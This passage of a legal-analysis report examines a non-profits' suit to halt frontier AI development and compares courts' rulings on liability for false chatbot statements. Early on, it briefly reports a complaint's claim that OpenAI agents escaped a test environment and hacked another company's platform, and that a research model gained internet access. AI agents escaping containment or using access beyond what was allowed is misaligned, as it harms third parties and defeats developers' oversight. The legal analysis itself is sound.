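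The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
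- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The non-profits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or property of the community.

The non-profits chose California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows orders against practices that a company has planned but not yet carried out. Yu and Hutson note that a negligence claim normally requires actual harm, so the risk of a future disaster is not enough. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023.

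They can also point to real incidents. Their complaint states that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also quotes warnings by the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25%. These warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew of a danger, but not of its size, because nobody can reliably calculate that percentage.

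A California precedent offers the non-profits some support. In 2017 an appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay for its removal. But lead paint had already poisoned children, and inspectors could find it in particular houses. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing before a disaster has happened.

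The US Supreme Court rejected a similar request in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states and others asked federal judges to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of five power companies as a public nuisance. The court refused because Congress had given that decision to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it observed that judges lack an agency's scientific resources. No agency has comparable authority over advanced AI, so the main reason for that ruling does not apply here, but the concern about expertise does. A judge who banned "more capable" models would have to define capability, choose tests for it and keep checking five companies' research, perhaps for years.

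A court could grant part of the request, by ordering a company to keep its test agents off the internet, more easily than it could order a general halt. Hacking has identifiable victims, and the judge would not have to decide how dangerous future AI will be. A general halt would also affect people who are not parties to the suit, such as patients who might benefit from AI research, and would leave competitors elsewhere free to continue. Legislatures are better placed to weigh these effects. By 13 November, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

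State governments have made similar requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states asked for a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Judges would find that condition very hard to apply because researchers do not agree on how to verify alignment.

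OpenAI said after Florida's request that it had paused training its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the pause began on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. The pause may therefore not be an example of a lawsuit changing a developer's behaviour before a ruling. Florida's motion was still pending in November.

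By contrast, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a lawsuit that four paying subscribers filed against those companies on 18 September for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The subscribers argue that such an agreement breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable, but accept that each company may slow down on its own.

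Both groups could win, because a halt ordered by a judge is not an agreement between competitors. But if the companies settled the non-profits' suit by jointly promising to slow down, they might give the subscribers better evidence of an illegal agreement. Congress could solve this problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which a court cannot do.

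## Where the courts agree and conflict, and what this does to coordination

No developer is known to have needed separate versions of its product to obey different courts' orders about the content of AI outputs. The rulings differ mainly in strictness, so a developer that satisfies the strictest court will normally satisfy the others. This makes coordination easier than the variety of laws suggests, but it could give the strictest court influence over what people in other countries can read.

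### The rulings side by side

| Ruling | Whose statement? | Fault required | Effect of a complaint | Effect of warnings | Remedy | Territory | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich (Google) | Google's own | No | Left open whether one is necessary | Users' ability to check is no defence | Injunction | Not limited to Germany | No, interim |
| Hamburg (xAI) | xAI's, at least by adoption | No | Not required | AI authorship is no defence | Injunction | Jurisdiction rested on German readers | No, interim |
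| Frankfurt (Google) | Probably undecided | Not reached | Not reached | Correction in the same text helped Google | None | Not reached | Interim, no known appeal |
| Berlin (Google) | Other people's content | Not reached | Not at issue | Links showed users it was a summary | None | Germany at most | Interim, no known appeal |
| Hamm (beauty clinic) | The clinic's own | No | Not required | Public awareness of AI errors is no defence | Injunction and €260 | Not discussed | No, appeal allowed |
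| Amsterdam (xAI) | Left open | Not for an injunction | Foundation had to seek talks before suing | Not at issue | Injunction | Protects people living in the Netherlands | Interim, no known appeal |
| Georgia (OpenAI) | Judged OpenAI as a publisher | Negligence; actual malice for public figures | Lack of one barred punitive damages | Helped OpenAI | None | Not at issue | Ended in the trial court |
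| Delaware (Google) | Not yet decided | Actual malice for public figures | May help to prove actual malice | Left for later | None yet | Not at issue | No, case continues |
| British Columbia (Air Canada) | The airline's own | Negligence, readily inferred | Not required | Link to the correct page did not help | C$812.02 | Not at issue | Air Canada said it would comply |
| Hangzhou (chatbot developer) | Not a promise by the company | Negligence | Not at issue | Helped the developer | None | Not at issue | Yes |

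"Not reached" means the judges decided the case on another ground. The table leaves out the Rome judgment, which was about a regulator's powers, and *Bouck*, which was about advertising fraud.

None of these courts let a company pass responsibility to the AI system itself. Most also asked how much control the company had over the output. The judges in Munich, Hamm and Amsterdam thought the company had enough control to prevent the harm, while those in Berlin and Hangzhou thought its influence was limited. The Berlin ruling may not help every company that offers AI search, because the judges in LG Berlin II (2026) contrasted Google with a website operator whose internal search function the Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2018. That operator had selected the results by analysing its customers' behaviour, so an online shop with an AI shopping assistant might lose even in Berlin.

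Three courts agree that health information needs particular care. The Hamm judges wrote that healthcare companies must meet especially strict standards, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW's copy of the judgment shows. The Frankfurt judges took a similar view of AI answers about surgery, and the Hangzhou court expects more from healthcare AI services.

The disagreement about warnings depends largely on what judges believe about ordinary users. The Hamm judges said they could assess how patients understand a chatbot's answers because they belong to the same public. The Munich and Berlin courts reached opposite conclusions within four days about how people read AI Overviews, and neither judgment cites a survey of users. Tests with real users might settle this better than further legal argument, for example by showing how many people notice a small grey note and whether it makes them doubt a confidently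 worded answer.

### One false statement in ten courts

Suppose a search engine's AI answer says that a furniture dealer with twelve employees takes deposits and never delivers. The linked pages are about another firm with a similar name, and a small note says that AI can make mistakes. The dealer complains and sends proof, but the developer does nothing for three weeks. A customer who believes the answer cancels a €4,000 order. In each row below, the dealer is based where the court sits. The last column is inference, since none of these courts has decided such a case, though the Munich court came close.

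| Court | What it has decided | Probable result for the dealer (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | Google must check an AI answer against its sources after a complaint | Injunction, almost certainly |
| Hamburg | xAI is liable for a false post from its chatbot's public account | Injunction, probably |
| Frankfurt | A false AI answer might be unlawful obstruction by a dominant company | Injunction possible, but only against a dominant developer |
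| Berlin | Google does not use a trademark by summarising pages that mention it | Uncertain |
| Hamm | A clinic is responsible for what its chatbot says about its doctors | Injunction if the answer came from a competitor's chatbot |
| Amsterdam | A company that controls an AI system can be ordered to prevent unlawful images | Injunction, probably |
| Georgia | OpenAI was not liable to a public figure who had suffered no harm | A trial is possible, with damages if the dealer proves negligence |
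| Delaware | Ignored letters may help to show fault | The claim survives a motion to dismiss |
| British Columbia | An airline must compensate a customer misled by its chatbot | The tribunal cannot hear defamation claims, so the dealer needs a court |
| Hangzhou | Reasonable care is enough if an answer is merely inaccurate | The dealer has a fair chance, because the developer ignored proof |

Berlin is the hardest court to predict. Its judges regarded AI answers as summaries of other people's pages, and a search engine is normally liable for such pages only after notice of an obvious violation. But none of the linked pages contains an accusation against this dealer, which undermines the view that the developer was only summarising. The dealer has also complained, whereas the perfume company told the court that its case was not about a failure to act after notice. A Berlin judge could therefore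 rule for the dealer without contradicting the perfume judgment.

In Georgia, the dealer's case would avoid most of the weaknesses that made the radio host Mark Walters lose his. The dealer is probably not a public figure, a reader believed the accusation, and the dealer can prove a loss. It would still need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done, and a court would be very unlikely to order the statement removed before trial.

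As a company, the dealer could not use the GDPR in Amsterdam. It would have to rely on the general rule about unlawful acts, and the judge would have to weigh the developer's freedom of expression, which was hardly an issue over sexualised images.

If the dealer had never complained, it would still have a good case in Hamburg, and in Hamm if a competitor's chatbot had made the statement. The Munich judges left this point open. But in Georgia, Delaware and Hangzhou, the dealer would probably lose unless it could show that the developer had been careless in some other way.

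### When two rulings really conflict

Two courts' rulings conflict if no output would satisfy both, which happens only when one court requires something that the other forbids. If one court bans an answer and another merely allows it, the developer can obey both by leaving the answer out. If ten courts each ban a different statement about a dealer, a system that refuses to discuss the dealer complies with all ten orders, though it may be a poor product.

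The orders from Munich, Hamburg, Hamm and Amsterdam are almost entirely prohibitions. The courts in Berlin, Frankfurt, Georgia and Hangzhou rejected claims, which leaves the companies free to be more careful than those courts required. The Canadian tribunal ordered only a payment. These rulings therefore differ only in strictness.

*Equustek* was a Canadian case about removing websites from Google's results worldwide. The American ruling left Google free to comply with the Canadian order, so the two rulings did not really conflict either.

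An American reader could not use the First Amendment to make a developer show an answer it had removed because of a European ruling. The amendment protects the right to receive information only against the government, and it does not oblige a private company to publish anything.

American consumer law is a more plausible source of conflict. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, warning that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws might be an unfair or deceptive practice. His letter was not a ruling, and its examples were European and British internet laws. If a court adopted his view, a developer that removed a true statement worldwide because of a European order might break American law. The developer could usually avoid this by removing the statement only in Europe, unless the order applied worldwide.

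A duty to speak could also arise within Germany. If Google left small dealers out of its AI answers to avoid lawsuits, a dealer might invoke the competition rule from the Frankfurt case. No court is known to have decided such a claim. If the dealer won, Google could no longer safely omit dealers, but the rulings would not conflict because an accurate answer could satisfy both courts.

Courts have so far come closest to a real conflict over storing outputs rather than showing them. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's outputs, including chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit. OpenAI objected that privacy laws might require it to delete some of them. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a European court might have found no violation. OpenAI's duty to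 keep new records ended that September, apparently before any European court had to decide the question.

### How courts could arrive at a common rule

A country's highest court usually settles disagreements between its judges on appeal. In Germany, the Hamm case could be the first to reach the Federal Court of Justice, which Vetrugno expects to take up the issue. But the clinic, which has permission to appeal, may choose not to. The association can also enforce the ban in the meantime if it provides security of €10,000 for each of the three titles. The clinic has already fixed its chatbot, so it may see little point in paying for an appeal.

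German courts have often been unable to resolve a legal question because the parties settled or withdrew the appeal first. Since October 2024, the Federal Court of Justice has been able to select an appeal that raises questions important to many other cases and answer them even if the appeal ends early. There may still be too few chatbot cases for it to use this power on them.

The Hamm case could also lead to a rule for the whole EU. The judges said their broad reading of a company's "conduct" matched the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which every member state must implement. If the directive's meaning is unclear, a court of last resort must normally refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would then guide judges across the EU.

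This route is much less useful for the Munich dispute, because the law on reputation is mostly national. The EU court could decide whether an AI Overview qualifies for the Digital Services Act's protection from liability for other people's content, but not how German law should balance a publisher's reputation against Google's freedom of expression. The GDPR's accuracy rule offers a better opportunity for false statements about people.

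In 2025, a Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google Ireland* to the EU Court of Justice, asking among other things whether a chatbot's provider is responsible under copyright law for reproducing a press article when the chatbot displays part of it in reply to a user. An answer on copyright would not settle who is liable for a false accusation, but lawyers would cite it.

In the United States, the Section 230 issue would have to reach an appeals court. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warned that the federal appeals court for the western states might never confirm the *Bouck* ruling. That outcome became more likely in June, when the trial judge dismissed the case for a different reason, so Meta had no need to challenge his view of Section 230.

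### Do judges cite each other across borders?

Judges in different countries could also converge by reading each other's rulings, but there is very little sign of this yet. The Munich, Berlin and Hamm judges cited no foreign court's ruling on AI outputs, though the Berlin court relied on the EU Court of Justice, whose case law is part of German law. The Munich judges did not cite the earlier German rulings from Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm either.

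Citations between courts in the same country are easier to find. The Aachen judges adopted the Munich reasoning, and the Delaware judge discussed the Georgia ruling in *Walters* at length before distinguishing it.

The clearest example of a court citing a foreign ruling involves older technology. A Hong Kong court drew on a British Columbia judgment, which had relied on Sookman's textbook on computer law. A textbook can help spread an idea to several courts because judges can use it without studying another country's cases.

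Lawyers are currently doing more than judges to spread these rulings. They compare them in newsletters, and the next claimant's lawyer may reuse the arguments. But short accounts can omit important details or get them wrong. Dentons' commentary *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* concludes that organisations "will be held responsible" for what their chatbots tell people, though the tribunal's decision binds no court. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), published by Deutsche Welle, dates the Munich ruling to 12 June, two weeks after the actual judgment. A developer in Toronto is more likely to see a headline about direct liability than paragraph 45 of the judgment, where the judges left open whether Google must have received a complaint.

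### Convergence or piecemeal rules?

Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging. Courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm applied different statutes but, in his view, kept "arriving at the same place". He concludes that a company is responsible for the statements of any generative system it puts between itself and the public.

Vetrugno's argument has some force because these judges apparently did not copy each other. Four courts that independently reject the same defence are better evidence than one court and three that copied it. But the Frankfurt court rejected the surgeons' application and may not have decided whose statement the summary was. Vetrugno also does not mention the Berlin ruling, which supports the opposite view. Agreement among German judges does not show that courts elsewhere will agree with them.

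DLA Piper compares the Canadian and Hamm decisions and calls them an "emerging common law of chatbots", though it acknowledges that neither came from a high-level court. Both companies had put a chatbot on their own website to answer questions about their own services. The decisions are a promising basis for a rule about deployers, but they offer little guidance on a general-purpose chatbot that invents an accusation against a stranger. They are also a common law only in a loose sense, since the Hamm judges did not refer to the Canadian decision.

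Yu and Hutson take the opposing view, calling the American rulings piecemeal. Their data suggest that many rulings give developers little technical guidance. Of the 342 opinions that were not about the use of AI in legal proceedings, 136 referred to AI without specifying the kind of system. An engineer can learn very little from a ruling about "artificial intelligence software" that does not describe how the software works.

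Judges often avoid broad statements about AI. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) wrote that the case revealed "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided Google's motion under established rules and declined to say whether such claims are viable.

On present evidence, "piecemeal" is the more accurate description. The courts largely agree that a company cannot blame its AI, but that defence was never very promising. They have not agreed on when a developer is at fault, whether a warning helps or what a claimant can obtain, and these points decide most cases. The best candidate for a wider common rule is a duty to investigate a specific complaint. The Munich and Aachen judges expected this of Google, and in the United States ignored complaints may help to prove fault.

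### Claimants choose courts, and companies choose which cases end early

Claimants have an incentive to choose a favourable court. Robby Starbuck lives in Tennessee and Google has its headquarters in California, but he could sue in Delaware because Google, like many other American companies, is registered there. Delaware's low threshold for letting a case proceed also helped him. Google argued that judges should screen defamation claims more strictly, and cited Delaware rulings that drew on federal cases. Adams found no Delaware authority that had raised the standard. One state's procedure can therefore expose a company to discovery over a product that people use everywhere.

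German claimants may have some choice too. The Munich judges based their local jurisdiction partly on the publishers' registered office and partly on people in their district being able to retrieve the AI Overviews. People can do that in almost every German court district, so a claimant might try to avoid Berlin. The choice of court can also limit the remedy, since the perfume company could have sought an EU-wide ban only in Ireland.

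If claimants prefer to sue in strict courts, those courts will shape more of the law and lenient courts will have fewer chances to disagree. Settlements can tilt the rulings the other way if developers settle with the strongest claimants and fight the weakest. OpenAI fought Walters's claim, for example, while Meta settled Starbuck's. Two cases do not prove that developers follow this strategy, but other developers and governments should be careful about drawing conclusions from the rulings that exist.

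In Germany, a penalty-backed promise like the one the publishers demanded from Google can also give the claimant what it wanted without a judge explaining the law for others.

### Small developers and industry standards

Complying with court rulings costs small developers relatively more. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms defending it against Walters, according to Eric Goldman's blog. A start-up might have to settle even a claim as weak as Walters's. Judges can adjust a penalty to a company's size, but they cannot do much about the cost of defending a case or checking complaints in twenty languages.

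The Munich judges left room for an argument that might suit a smaller company. Google gave them no evidence that liability would make AI search impossible, but a small search company might be able to show with real figures that checking each answer would put it out of business. The judges might still reply that nobody needs AI summaries to use the internet. For a deployer, though, compliance can be cheap, as the German clinic's quick repair showed.

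The judge in *Walters* compared OpenAI's precautions with those of the industry. Goldman expects this test to produce expensive arguments about what the industry is and which standards it follows, which would be another difficulty for small developers. But the test also gives developers a reason to coordinate. If they published a common procedure for complaints, a small company could follow it and cite it in court.

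Large developers might write a standard that is convenient for them, but American courts can reject such a standard. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable partly because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Most tug companies did not supply radios either, but the judges said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could say the same about developers that all relied on a small grey note.

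### What governments can take from the rulings

Governments cannot coordinate court rulings directly, because a minister who negotiates an agreement on AI cannot promise how independent judges will decide the next defamation case. But the legislature can change the law that judges apply, and may find a rule easier to adopt if courts have already tried it. The EU did this when it wrote the right to be forgotten into the GDPR.

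California's 2025 law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy is a possible example, since it resembles the Canadian and Hamm rulings. According to DLA Piper, defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and others' share of the fault. The firm does not claim that California took the idea from Canada, and the law came before the Hamm ruling.

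Public bodies have begun to notice the rulings. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which belongs to the Council of Europe, has summarised the Amsterdam order, and Germany's media regulators commissioned a legal opinion that discusses liability for AI answers. But no government or international body is known to have proposed a rule expressly based on one of these rulings. This is unsurprising because most are less than a year old and several could still change on appeal.

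A duty to check complaints would be the easiest rule to copy. Grünecker prefers the Berlin court's view of search engines, but it finds support in the EU's transparency code for the Munich judges' concern that providers should respond to complaints. A legislature could adopt this duty without deciding who is the author of an AI output. It could also set general rules on details that judges have had no occasion to settle, such as how many days a developer has to reply, what proof the complainant must send, and whether an email counts if the company prefers an online form.
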